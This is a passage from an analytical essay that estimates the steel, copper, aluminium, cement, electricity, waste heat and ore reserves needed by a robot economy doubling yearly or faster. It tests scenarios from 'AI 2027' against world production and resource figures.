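The high estimate is probably more accurate for a robot economy, because a planner who wants fast growth would copy a modern factory rather than an average one.

There is one more step. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40 of them, so a robot that works around the clock, with some time off for charging and repairs, does the work of about four people. It doesn't need four people's equipment, though. Where a machine now stands idle at night, the robot can use the same one for all four shifts. Where the equipment already runs day and night, as in power plants, smelters and pipelines, four times the work needs four times the equipment. If a third of industrial capital is of this second kind, a robot needs the equipment of two jobs:

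⅓ × 4 + ⅔ × 1 = 2.

If the continuous share were a half, the answer would be 2.5, so the result isn't very sensitive to this guess.

| | Per robot | 17 million robots | 277 million robots | 1.1 billion robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 20–60 t | 0.3–1 billion t | 5.5–17 billion t | 22–66 billion t |
| Copper | 0.35–1.05 t | 6–18 million t | 97–290 million t | 0.4–1.2 billion t |
| Aluminium | 0.75–2.25 t | 13–38 million t | 210–620 million t | 0.8–2.5 billion t |
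| Cement | 55–110 t | 0.9–1.9 billion t | 15–30 billion t | 60–120 billion t |

The middle column shows a stock of 277 million robots, which the yearly case reaches at the end of 2032. Working around the clock, they would do the work of 1.1 billion people, slightly more than all the industrial and transport workers in the world. They would need additional industry perhaps half as large as the world's present industry if it runs day and night, or 1.5 times as large if it is as well equipped as industry in rich countries.

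At 1.1 billion robots, the high estimate for copper exceeds all the copper that people have ever mined.

The estimate per job can also be used to check the claim in *AI 2027* that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The car industry, including parts makers, employs about 14 million people and makes about 135 million tonnes of cars a year, or nearly 10 tonnes per worker. With 10 to 30 tonnes of steel behind each job, the industry needs one to three years to make its own weight in cars, even without counting its other suppliers.

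### What could make the bill smaller

These numbers already include the largest saving, which comes from leaving out the homes, shops, schools and hospitals that robots don't need. This removes about 70% of the steel and an even larger share of the stone and concrete. Van Engelenburg, Berrill and colleagues (2026), in *Material circularity strategies in the stock-flow-service nexus*, put all the material in use, from gravel to copper, at 81 tonnes per person. Much of it lies under roads. According to *Material and carbon implications of future mobility infrastructure expansion around the world*, roads, railways and similar infrastructure contain 355 billion tonnes of material, three-quarters of it sand, gravel and crushed stone. About half of the total is in local and rural roads, few of which a compact industrial zone needs.

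Running machines at night is the second large saving, and the table also includes it. Without night running, each robot would need four jobs' worth of equipment, and every figure in the table would double.

A robot economy that doubles every year produces almost no scrap of its own, because nearly everything in it is new. China has had a milder version of this problem. Wang and colleagues found that its steel stock was 8.6 years old on average, far too young to supply much scrap, so its mills had to rely on iron ore. Worldwide, old products released about 427 million tonnes of steel scrap in 2015. Steelmakers already use most of this scrap, and it is included in today's output of 1.9 billion tonnes of steel, so robot makers who bought it would be taking it from other users.

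Recycling would add to the metal supply only by recovering what now goes to waste. Of the 13.7 million tonnes of copper that left use in 2020, recyclers collected 5.9 million. The International Copper Association's model cannot fully account for the rest, some of which probably ends up in landfills or as an impurity in recycled steel. If cheap robot labour could recover all of it, the extra 7 million tonnes or so a year would equip about 20 million robots at the low estimate of copper per robot, or 7 million at the high one. That would help in the first two years of the yearly case but matter little afterwards.

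The landfills themselves are a larger source. The 200 million tonnes of copper that Glöser and colleagues count as lost by 2010 would be enough for 190 to 570 million robots. But much of it is spread too thinly to recover, and nobody has tried to dig up copper from landfills on this scale.

Materials could also come from taking apart things that people no longer need. The steel in the world's fossil fuel infrastructure could supply 22 to 67 million robots, but a growing robot economy would have reason to keep its power plants and pipelines until it had replaced them. In an ordinary energy transition, the metal becomes available slowly. *A key feedback loop* projects that retiring oil, gas and coal facilities will supply 40 to 45 million tonnes of steel a year by 2050, about 2% of current steel output.

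### What could make it larger

Machines that run day and night wear out sooner. Song and colleagues assume an average life of 30 years for machinery, and if wear depends only on hours of use, running four shifts instead of one would cut this to seven or eight years. In a normal economy that would be expensive. In a fast-growing one it hardly matters, because few of the machines are old. If equipment lasts L years and the stock doubles every T years, replacement adds

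1 ÷ (2^(L/T) − 1)

to the demand for new equipment. With yearly doubling and a life of seven years, the addition is less than 1%. With a life of five years, which is typical for AI chips, it is 3%. It reaches a third only if equipment lasts just two years. The bill for short-lived equipment would come later, when growth slowed and everything built during the boom began to wear out at about the same time.

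Much of the computing that controls the robots may happen in data centres, whose needs are harder to estimate. S&P Global describes data centres as a new and rapidly growing source of copper demand, for power delivery and cooling inside the building and for the grid that supplies it. If a server with eight AI chips draws 12 kW and can control thirty robots, each robot needs 0.4 kW of data centre capacity. At very roughly 30 tonnes of copper per megawatt, this comes to 12 kg per robot, which is twice as much as in the robot itself but a small addition to the low estimate of 350 kg. If the robots needed ten times as much computing, that estimate would rise by a third.

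The table leaves out two factors that could add to these needs. Solar panels, batteries and long power lines take more metal for the same output than the gas and coal plants in today's stock, and mines need more machinery per tonne of metal as ore grades fall.

### Would converting old factories save much?

In *AI 2027*, the zones begin by converting existing factories. Taking over the world's entire car industry would give the robots the equipment of 14 million jobs, enough for about 7 million robots if each uses two jobs' worth.

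The slow case has only 3 to 8 million robots at the end of 2030, so the 7 million that converted car plants could make would cover nearly all of them, and factories would need little new metal before then. In the yearly case, robot output is already 12 million a year at the end of 2028, so 7 million robots are seven months' production. In the fast case, they are less than two months' production.

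Conversion may save less metal than this suggests, because a car plant does not have all the right machines. A robot maker could use its building, cranes and power connection, and many of its welding arms and machine tools, but would have little use for the huge presses that stamp doors and bonnets. Converting the plant also adds no mines, smelters or power plants. The existing ones already run day and night, so robot makers would have to outbid their current customers or build more.

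The robots could go further and take over all of the world's industry. If it ran day and night and was partly rebuilt to get the right mix of equipment, it could employ about 500 million robots. The robot stock reaches that number at the end of 2033 in the yearly case and in March 2030 in the fast case. No industry would then be left to produce goods for people. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI gets everything humans have built, but only after mid-2030. During the build-up before that, converting existing industry gives the robots a head start of months. The metal for later doublings has to come from new production.

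### Yearly demand in the three cases

If supporting capital grows in step with the robots, each new robot needs 20 to 60 tonnes of steel for that capital in the year it starts work. In the yearly case, the 192 million robots being added per year at the end of 2032 would need 3.8 to 11.5 billion tonnes of steel a year. The table compares these amounts with current world output, which includes recycled steel and copper but only newly smelted aluminium. The table leaves out the metal in the robots themselves, which would add less than 3% to any row.

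| Share of current world output | Slow, end of 2030: 10 million robots a year | Yearly, end of 2030: 48 million | Yearly, end of 2032: 192 million | Yearly, end of 2034, or fast, end of 2029: 768 million | Fast, mid-2030: 3.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 11–32% | 50–150% | 2–6 times | 8–24 times | 33–98 times |
| Copper | 12–36% | 58–174% | 2.3–7 times | 9–28 times | 37–112 times |
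| Aluminium | 10–31% | 50–150% | 2–6 times | 8–24 times | 32–97 times |
| Cement | 14–28% | 66–132% | 2.6–5.3 times | 11–21 times | 43–85 times |

The rows look alike because the estimate assumes the same mix of materials as today's industry, though aluminium could replace some of the copper if copper ran short. The differences between the columns matter more than those between the rows. Counting only the robots, magnets run short first, at 66 million robots a year. With the supporting capital included, making somewhere between 32 and 95 million robots a year would take all the steel the world now produces. Production enters that range in mid-2030 and leaves it at the end of 2031 in the yearly case, and has reached it by early 2029 in the fast case. Engineers can design motors without rare earths, but they have no comparable substitute for steel in factories, power plants and railways.

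## How much electricity would the growing stock use?

In the yearly case, the robots and the industries that multiply them would use between 8,600 and 17,400 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year at the end of 2032. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The robots themselves would use less than a third of the electricity. More than half would go into producing aluminium, steel, copper and cement for new factories, mines and power plants.

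Every working robot needs electricity for its motors and for the AI that controls it, so this demand rises with the number of robots. Producing the materials and building the power plants for each new robot also takes electricity, and that demand depends on how many robots are being added. Two economies with the same number of robots can therefore need very different amounts of electricity if one is adding robots faster.

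### Running the robots

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder assumes that a robot installing power equipment draws roughly 1 kW. A robot that draws 1 kW all year uses 8.76 MWh, a little less than an average American household. At that rate, the 277 million robots that exist at the end of 2032 in the yearly case would draw 277 GW, or about 2,400 TWh a year.

ARate of 1 kW is too high for a present-day humanoid. Tesla's Optimus, whose 2.3 kWh battery lasts about eight hours, draws 0.29 kW on average. When Tesla presented the prototype in 2022, it said the robot drew about 100 watts sitting and 500 watts walking briskly. Charging losses add perhaps a tenth. With those losses included, 277 million such robots would use around 800 TWh a year instead of 2,400.

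But a robot workforce also includes machines that move heavy loads. A large welding arm can draw several kilowatts while it works, and an electric excavator draws far more. Joints without rare earth magnets would also use more power. The totals below assume an average of 1 kW per robot, which is reasonable for a mixed workforce.

### Running their AI

The estimate for computing starts from the human brain. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed several ways of estimating how much computing it would take to match a brain. He concluded that 10^15 operations a second (one petaflop per second) would more likely than not be enough.

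A current server with eight AI chips performs about 30 petaflops per second and draws 12 kW. A person works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so replacing one worker takes 0.23 petaflops per second when averaged over the year. One server can therefore replace 130 workers. A robot that works around the clock does the work of four people, so the same server can control about 32 robots:

12 kW ÷ 32 = 0.37 kW, or roughly 0.4 kW per robot.

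Controlling 277 million robots would take 110 GW, or 970 TWh a year, about as much electricity as all the world's data centres are expected to use in 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centre consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. Cooling would add to the robots' figure, as would any AI that designs products or plans the zones.

Computing power is by far the most uncertain number in this estimate. Carlsmith's plausible range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, a factor of ten thousand. The low end implies 4 watts per robot and 10 TWh a year for the whole stock. The high end implies 40 kW per robot and 97,000 TWh a year, more than three times the world's present electricity use.

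The high end is unlikely to matter, though. It would require more than three servers per robot, and a shortage of chips would stop the growth long before a shortage of electricity did. Much robot work is also repetitive and shouldn't need anything close to the computing power of a whole brain. The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year recently. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate that chips of the current kind could still do about 200 times as much computing per joule.

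But the IEA also reports that reasoning and agentic tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. The computing a robot does to plan its own work is closer to those tasks. The figure of 0.4 kW is a guess in the middle of a very wide range.

### Making the metals

Aluminium takes the most electricity per tonne of the main industrial metals. Smelters dissolve aluminium oxide in a bath of molten salt and pass a current through it, which separates the metal from the oxygen. The current has to supply the energy to break the chemical bonds, which sets a minimum for electricity use. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* puts this minimum at 29 MJ per kilogram, or 8 MWh per tonne. Actual smelters use about 15 MWh per tonne.

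Steel is different because steelmakers can produce it in several ways. In a blast furnace, carbon from coal removes the oxygen from iron ore, and the mill generates much of its own electricity from the leftover gases. Natural gas or hydrogen can also remove the oxygen, in a different kind of furnace, but making hydrogen from water takes a great deal of electricity. Steelmakers can also use scrap, which only needs to be melted.

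The table gives typical round figures for current plants. The steel figures include refining the iron into steel.

| Per tonne | Electricity | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium, from ore | 15 MWh | 6 MWh |
| Copper, from ore | 5 MWh | 5 MWh |
| Steel, with coal | 0.3 MWh | 6 MWh |
| Steel, with natural gas | 0.7 MWh | 3 MWh |
| Steel, with hydrogen | 3.5 MWh | little |
| Steel, from scrap | 0.5 MWh | little |
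| Cement | 0.1 MWh | 1 MWh |

As a rough check, Binder gives 76 MJ per kilogram for producing aluminium from ore and 37 MJ per kilogram for copper (21 and 10 MWh per tonne). Such figures often count the energy in the fuel burned to generate electricity, rather than the electricity itself, so they need not match exactly. For carbon steel, Binder uses 13 MJ per kilogram (3.6 MWh per tonne), which is between the figures for the scrap and coal routes.

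Each new robot needs 20 to 60 tonnes of steel in its supporting capital, plus the aluminium, copper and cement worked out earlier. With coal-based steel, producing these materials takes about 25 MWh of electricity per new robot in the low estimate (11 for aluminium, 6 for steel, 5.5 for cement and a little under 2 for copper) and 68 MWh in the high estimate. The aluminium in the robot's own body adds only 0.3 MWh.

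In the yearly case, output reaches 192 million robots a year at the end of 2032, and making their materials would take 4,700 to 13,100 TWh a year. Aluminium accounts for nearly half of this energy, although the robots contain almost thirty times as much steel by weight.

Making all the steel with hydrogen would take 70 to 210 MWh of electricity per new robot. The materials would then need 17,000 to 50,000 TWh a year, up to 1.7 times the world's current electricity use. A fast-growing robot economy would have too little scrap to avoid this by recycling steel. Electricity demand therefore depends heavily on whether the zones burn coal or gas, and planners who want to build quickly would have a strong reason to burn them.

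Better technology can't save much energy here. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, the best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice the physical minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

### Building the power system

A power plant takes energy to build. If a power system needs a payback time of P years to produce the energy that went into building it, and it doubles every T years, then construction takes up this share of its output:

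0.693 × P ÷ T.

Binder's input-output model gives a payback time of 0.082 years, or one month, for today's mix of power plants. The figure is low because it counts only electricity, and most of the energy for building today's plants comes from fuel burned directly in furnaces, kilns and trucks. Construction would use 6% of the electricity generated with yearly doubling and 23% with doubling every three months.

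If solar panels supply all the power and electricity replaces every fuel, the model's payback time rises to 1.6 years. With yearly doubling, building new panels would then take 111% of the electricity the existing panels generate, for as long as the doubling continued. Estimates that add up the energy needed to make each part of a present-day solar plant give a shorter payback time, about one year. At that figure, construction would still take 69% of the output, leaving less than a third for the robots, their AI and the smelters.

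The fast case could run on solar power alone only if the panels' payback time were well under four months. With present-day panels, the robots would therefore need fossil fuels, or energy from the rest of the economy, to sustain either of the two faster growth paths.

### The total for each case

The next table assumes today's methods, meaning coal-based steel and the current mix of power plants. For the slow case, it uses the top of the range, which is 8 million robots at work and 10 million made a year. The totals are slightly too high because they count some of the metal in new power plants twice, once under materials and once under the power system.

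| TWh a year | Running the robots | Running their AI | Materials | Power system | Total | Compared with world use in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, end of 2030 | 70 | 28 | 250–680 | 40–90 | 380–870 | 1–3% |
| Yearly, end of 2030 | 600 | 240 | 1,200–3,300 | 120–250 | 2,100–4,400 | 7–15% |
| Yearly, end of 2032 | 2,400 | 970 | 4,700–13,100 | 490–990 | 8,600–17,400 | 30–61% |
| Yearly, end of 2034 | 9,700 | 3,900 | 18,800–52,200 | 2,000–4,000 | 34,000–70,000 | 1.2–2.4 times |
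| Fast, end of 2029 | 2,400 | 970 | 18,800–52,200 | 6,500–16,400 | 29,000–72,000 | 1–2.5 times |
| Fast, mid-2030 | 9,700 | 3,900 | 75,000–209,000 | 26,000–65,000 | 115,000–288,000 | 4–10 times |

The slow case would barely increase electricity demand. If converted car plants built most of its robots, it would need little more than the 100 TWh for running the robots and their AI, about a fifth of what data centres used in 2025.

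The United States generates about 4,400 TWh of electricity a year and China a little over 10,000. If the robot stock doubled every year, it would need between half and all of American output at the end of 2030. Two years later it would need two to four times American output, or roughly 0.8 to 1.7 times China's.

The yearly case at the end of 2032 and the fast case at the end of 2029 have the same 277 million robots, but the fast case needs three to four times the electricity. Most of the electricity goes into building new robots. Running the robots and their AI takes more electricity than making materials only if the doubling time exceeds about 1.4 years at the low estimate for materials, or 3.8 years at the high estimate.

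These totals omit the machines that the robots work with in ordinary factories, such as lathes, presses, pumps and plastic moulders. Industry uses about two-fifths of the world's electricity, and aluminium, steel, copper and cement probably take a quarter of that. This leaves nearly 9,000 TWh for the rest of industry. The 277 million robots would do slightly more work than all of today's industrial and transport workers, so their machines might need about another 9,000 TWh. This would bring demand in the yearly case at the end of 2032 to between 60 and 90% of present world use. The true addition is probably smaller, because a robot economy needs little food processing, paper or textiles.

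Binder gets a similar result by a different method, modelling the whole American economy as it shifts towards building robots. In his model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production grows from near zero to tens of millions a year.

Official forecasts are far lower. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects world demand to rise by about 1,100 TWh a year until 2030. In the yearly case, the robot economy's demand alone would reach that rate of growth between mid-2029 and mid-2030. The IEA has also modelled the effect of AI on economic growth and finds that this effect might raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035. That estimate assumes that AI mainly helps low-energy, knowledge-intensive services in rich countries, and it does not include robots building factories.

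### Does waste heat rule this out?

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Some critics of explosive growth argue that this heat sets a limit no technology can remove. Herrmann-Pillath (2025) concludes in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* that explosive growth in AI can't produce explosive economic growth because thermodynamic constraints tighten too quickly. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) argues that Earth's heat balance has only a small margin and that growth in computing threatens it.

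The principle is correct, but whether it matters for robots depends on how much heat they release. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that the 180,000 TWh of energy people used in 2022 averages 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface. Human-emitted greenhouse gases trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much. The same calculation gives 0.0001 watts per square metre for all the world's data centres. Their consumption would have to double almost fifteen times for their heat to match what those gases trap today.

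Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming from a simple balance. The Earth has to radiate away all the heat it receives, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. For small amounts of extra heat Q, the warming is approximately

ΔT = T × Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S),

where T is the Earth's average surface temperature (288 kelvin), A is the share of sunlight it reflects (0.3) and S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (about 1,361 watts per square metre). Each extra watt per square metre then warms the surface by 0.3°C. The table uses their full formula, which also holds for large amounts of heat.

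| Doublings of present energy use | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1°C |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.8°C |
| 8 | 10 | 3°C |
| 10 | 41 | 12°C |

The formula is likely to understate the warming because it leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour and melting ice, which could double or triple the warming. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to the waste heat projected for the United States and western Europe in 2100, they got 0.36°C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. But a factor of three is less than two doublings, so it doesn't much change the conclusion that waste heat becomes a serious climate problem after about five or six doublings of all human energy use.

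The robots start from almost nothing, so their first several doublings barely change total energy use. In the yearly case, they would use very roughly 55,000 to 140,000 TWh a year at the end of 2032, counting the coal for steel, the fuel for cement kilns and the heat lost in power stations. That is 30 to 75% of what people use now, so the total would not yet have doubled once, and the direct warming would be under 0.01°C. If growth continued at the same pace, the total would double for the sixth time around 2040. In the fast case, it would do so in the first half of 2031. Oceans take decades to warm fully, so the temperature would lag behind the release of heat.

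Carbon dioxide would be a problem much sooner if the energy came from coal.

Some versions of the objection use a much more distant limit. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about their work, explains that this would take 67 years at 15% yearly growth, the recent rate for AI's electricity demand. That is about fourteen doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would get there in fourteen years. The planet would become uninhabitable for people well before then. This is a good reason to think that yearly doubling on Earth can't continue into the late 2040s, but we can infer little from it about the years before 2035.

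With solar power, the stock would reach the limit later, because most of the sunlight that panels absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. Panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's formula, a panel that reflects 10% of sunlight, on ground that reflects 30%, adds heat equal to 22% of the power it absorbs. The formula treats all the absorbed power as usable, but a real panel turns about a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, so the extra heat roughly equals the electricity generated. A coal plant releases two to three times as much heat as electricity. Panels over dark ocean, which reflects very little, would add almost no heat.

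Davidson and colleagues estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the present economy captures, enough for between eleven and twelve doublings of energy use. If the solar panels were on bright ground, waste heat would become a problem well before all the available sunlight was in use.

Heat could be a local problem much earlier. If the stock in the yearly case released all its heat at the end of 2032 in zones totalling 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of South Korea, they would give off 60 to 160 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 from sunlight at a sunny site. Balbi and Lingam note that waste heat already contributes noticeably to warming in large, dense cities. The zones would need a lot of cooling water, or more space between the factories.

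## Is there enough ore and fuel in the ground?

Known and expected deposits hold enough iron, aluminium and copper for roughly 4 to 16 billion robots and the industry that supports them. The robot stock reaches those numbers between late 2036 and late 2038 in the yearly case, and between the end of 2030 and mid-2031 in the fast case. Oil would run short earlier, after about one more economy of today's size was built. Gas would last for several such economies, and coal for many.

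A material can run short even when there is enough in the ground, if miners can't extract it fast enough. The copper shortage that S&P Global forecasts for 2040 comes from having too few mines. Fortune (2026) reports forecast demand of 42 million tonnes for that year, and mining companies already have reserves of 980 million tonnes, enough for 23 years at that rate. Copper prices also rose from just over $8,000 a tonne in April 2025 to more than $13,000 in January 2026 because of tariffs and mine disruptions, while the amount in the ground barely changed.

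### Reserves and resources

Reserves are the deposits that companies can mine profitably today. Resources also include known or estimated deposits that are not yet profitable to mine. The US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) describes reserves as a "working inventory". Exploration costs money, so a company with decades of reserves has little reason to look for more. World copper reserves are now over 3.5 times what they were in 1970, although miners have since extracted much more copper than the 1970 reserves contained.

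Resources are a better guide than reserves to what a growing robot economy could use, but they are less certain. Flanagan gives an assessment for 2015 of 1.5 billion tonnes of copper in identified deposits and another 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones. Some writers put identified resources at 2.1 billion tonnes, but that figure includes 600 million tonnes already mined.

The iron figures below come from a table in Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The aluminium figures come from converting bauxite, the usual aluminium ore, to metal at today's ratio of about six tonnes to one. The last column uses the earlier estimates of the metal needed for each robot.

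| Billion tonnes of metal | In use today | Reserves | Resources | Robots that the resources could equip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel | 35 | 87 | over 260 | 4–13 billion |
| Aluminium | 1.3 | 4.6 | 9–12 | 4–16 billion |
| Copper | 0.46 | 0.98 | 5 | 5–14 billion |

Iron supplies are more secure than copper supplies, although this measure doesn't show it. Iron makes up 5.8% of the continental crust and aluminium 8% (Skinner 1979, *Earth resources*). Both form their own minerals in many ordinary rocks, so if the robots used up the known deposits, they could move on to slightly poorer ones. Copper is much rarer, and its poorer sources are of a different kind.

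### How cost rises as ore gets poorer

An ore's grade is the share of its mass that is the wanted metal. A mine working copper ore with a grade of 0.5% must dig up and grind about 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper. At 0.25% it needs about 400 tonnes, which takes twice as many trucks, crushers and mills. Open-pit mines must also remove barren rock, about 2.5 tonnes for every tonne of ore in Skinner's typical case.

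After grinding, the mill separates the copper mineral from the rest of the rock, usually by flotation, in which air bubbles carry the mineral grains to the surface of a tank. This produces a concentrate that is up to 30% copper. The smelter receives much the same concentrate whatever the ore's grade, so smelting costs hardly change as ores get poorer.

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder treats the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal as inversely proportional to the ore grade. One comparison of 34 metals found a weaker effect than this when it included smelting. The effect was stronger in another study that covered mining and milling alone, because poor ores often need finer grinding.

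Binder then asks what ores an economy 2, 5 or 10 times today's size would have to use if extraction grew in proportion. For iron, mining capital per tonne rises only 1.2-fold in an economy five times larger and 1.4-fold in one ten times larger, because even the poorest ores in use contain about 30% iron, compared with 65% in the best. Binder gives the same multipliers for aluminium, whose main cost is the electricity for smelting.

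Aluminium also has a fallback if bauxite runs out. Skinner cites a calculation that making aluminium oxide from a clay containing 16% aluminium would take about 28 MWh of heat per tonne of metal. Smelting would take another 15 MWh of electricity, bringing the total to about twice what bauxite requires today.

Copper ore grades have already fallen from roughly 2% in 1900 to 0.5% now. In Chile they fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013, while the mines' energy use rose by 46%, partly because the mines also produced more. Miners have used up most of the unusually rich ore, and the grade they now mine is close to the average of what remains.

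The next table gives Binder's estimates for copper. The last row applies them to the cost of new mines, which S&P Global (2025) puts at $22,359 per tonne of yearly output, averaged over 26 projects due to start by 2030.

| Copper | Today | 2 times today's economy | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade of the poorest ore needed | 0.5% (average) | 0.37% | 0.25% | 0.15% |
| Ore per tonne of copper | 200 t | 270 t | 400 t | 670 t |
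| Mining capital per tonne, compared with today | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Cost of a tonne of yearly output | $22,000 | $31,000 | $45,000 | $74,000 |

Building a second copy of today's economy takes about as much metal as building 0.5 to 1.7 billion robots and their supporting capital. In the yearly case, the economy reaches twice today's size (the first column of growth) between late 2033 and mid-2035.

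The estimates are probably too pessimistic about how quickly ore grades fall. Only about 460 million tonnes of copper are still in use, but Binder assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined is, so that each copy of the economy needs another 800 million tonnes. An economy ten times today's size would need 7.2 billion more tonnes at 800 million per copy, but 4.1 billion at 460 million, which is just within the 5 billion that Flanagan reports.

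### The mineralogical barrier

The cost rises smoothly only while copper occurs in minerals that a mill can separate. Skinner, a geologist at Yale, argued that scarce metals stop occurring in such minerals below a certain grade.

In ordinary rock, a copper atom usually takes the place of a more common atom in the crystal of another mineral, often a dark mica called biotite. Copper forms separate minerals only where an unusual geological process has concentrated it beyond what these crystals can absorb, which is roughly 0.1%. Above that grade, grinding frees the copper mineral and flotation collects it. Below it, there are no copper mineral grains to collect, so a refiner would have to break down the mica chemically.

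Skinner estimated the energy this would take by comparing biotite with clay, for which engineers had already worked out the energy needed to extract aluminium. The first three rows of the table convert Skinner's estimates to MWh per tonne of copper, and the last row extends the calculation to poorer rock.

| Source of copper | Energy per tonne |
|---|---|
| Sulphide ore, 0.7% copper | 34 MWh |
| Sulphide ore, 0.1% copper | 162 MWh |
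| Ordinary rock, 0.1% copper | 1,570 MWh |
| Ordinary rock, 0.01% copper | 15,700 MWh |

The absolute figures are higher than those for current mines, but the ratio between ordinary rock and sulphide ore matters more. At the same grade, extracting copper from ordinary rock takes ten times as much energy as extracting it from sulphide ore. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a ratio of 100 to 1,000, and most of the difference comes from the lower grade of ordinary rock. Large bodies of it contain well under 0.1% copper, and at 0.01% the energy needed is almost a hundred times that for the poorest sulphide ore. Producing today's 23 million tonnes of copper a year from such rock would take about twice all the energy people now use.

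Geologists are less sure how much copper lies above the barrier. Skinner thought the distribution of copper by grade has two peaks, a small one for ores and a much larger one for common rock, with little in between. The alternative is a single smooth distribution, with the amount of copper increasing as the grade falls towards that of ordinary rock. Auping (2014), in *Modelling the Skinner Thesis*, notes that Gerst, who published the best-known analysis of copper grades in 2008, could not tell which theory was right. The deposits Gerst studied would look much the same under either one.

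Auping also simulated both distributions under sixteen demand scenarios. Grades fell more slowly with two peaks than with one, the opposite of what people usually infer from Skinner's theory. A likely reason is that a separate ore peak leaves more copper at the grades miners use now, so they reach the poor ores later, though the situation is worse once they do.

Critics also point out that what counts as ore depends on technology. Around 1890, South African gold miners reached ore that their existing methods handled badly, and cyanide, which dissolves gold, saved the industry. That problem was easier than extracting copper atoms scattered through crystals, because the gold was still present as small particles of metal. Releasing the copper would require breaking down whole crystals, which takes much more energy with any known method.

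The chemistry behind the barrier is sound, but the ore grade at which it occurs and the amount of copper above that grade are uncertain. The barrier matters only for an economy approaching ten times today's size. Conventional mills would need some improvement before then, because their practical limit is ore with about 0.2% copper.

### Aluminium in place of copper

A robot economy would not have to dissolve mica for its power cables, because aluminium can carry the current instead. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same cross-section, so an aluminium wire has to be thicker:

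1 ÷ 0.61 = 1.64 times the cross-section.

Aluminium is also much lighter, with 0.3 times copper's density. The thicker wire therefore weighs

1.64 × 0.3 = 0.49 times as much.

Half a tonne of aluminium replaces a tonne of copper. Smelting that half tonne takes 7.5 MWh of electricity and 3 MWh of fuel, compared with 5 MWh of each for a tonne of copper today, so the total energy hardly changes. As copper ores get poorer, aluminium compares more favourably.

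Some of this saving is no longer available, because most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Flanagan lists further uses where aluminium can replace copper, including electrical equipment, car radiators and refrigeration tubes. Optical fibre can replace copper in telecommunications, and plastic can replace it in water pipes.

Replacing copper with aluminium works badly where space is tight. An aluminium-wound motor is about 1.3 times as large for the same output, which is acceptable for a factory pump but not for a robot's finger or elbow. Circuit boards and chips have no room for thicker conductors. Aluminium connections also need more care, because the metal quickly forms an insulating oxide layer and slowly deforms under a tight screw.

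The robots themselves need little copper. At 6 kg each, ten billion of them would take 60 million tonnes, less than three years of current mining. Replacing four-fifths of the copper in the supporting capital with aluminium would add 140 kg of aluminium per robot to the 750 kg already in the low estimate. The zones could then keep their copper for small motors and electronics.

### Nickel, lithium and the seabed

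Nickel grades could fall faster than copper grades. Only 1.7% of the world's nickel resources are in the richest tenth of its ores, compared with 15 to 20% for iron, so miners would soon have to use poor deposits. Binder estimates that the capital needed to mine each tonne would rise 2.5-fold in an economy five times today's size and 4-fold in an economy ten times today's size. Most nickel goes into stainless steel and some types of battery, but batteries based on iron and phosphate need neither nickel nor cobalt.

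Lithium is much less of a concern. At 0.3 kg per robot, today's reserves of 30 million tonnes would supply the batteries of 100 billion humanoids. Large batteries for storing solar power would use far more lithium, but iron-based batteries could store that power instead. Dysprosium, the rare earth that protects magnets from heat, gets expensive mainly because miners must dig up large amounts of unwanted rare earths with it.

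Shortages of minor elements are more likely to rule out particular designs than to stop growth. Iridium, for example, is used in one type of machine that splits water to make hydrogen. A gigawatt of these machines needs about 400 kg of iridium, and the world produces 7 to 8 tonnes a year, enough for about 20 gigawatts. Steelmakers who wanted hydrogen could instead use alkaline machines, which contain no iridium.

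Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a very light solar power system that uses some technology not yet in mass production. To supply 100 terawatts, five or six times the world's present energy use, the system would need more caesium and iodine than current reserves contain. Seawater could supply the iodine, and other panel designs could avoid the caesium. The system would need only 88 million tonnes of copper, about four years of mining.

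The deep seabed has another large store of metal. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, has about 21 billion tonnes of potato-sized lumps called polymetallic nodules at depths of 4 to 6 km. They contain nearly 6 billion tonnes of manganese, 270 million of nickel, 230 million of copper and 50 million of cobalt. The nickel is about twice the reserves on land and the cobalt more than four times. The copper is enough for only 220 to 660 million robots. In the yearly case, once there were several hundred million robots, the nodules would postpone a copper shortage by less than a year.

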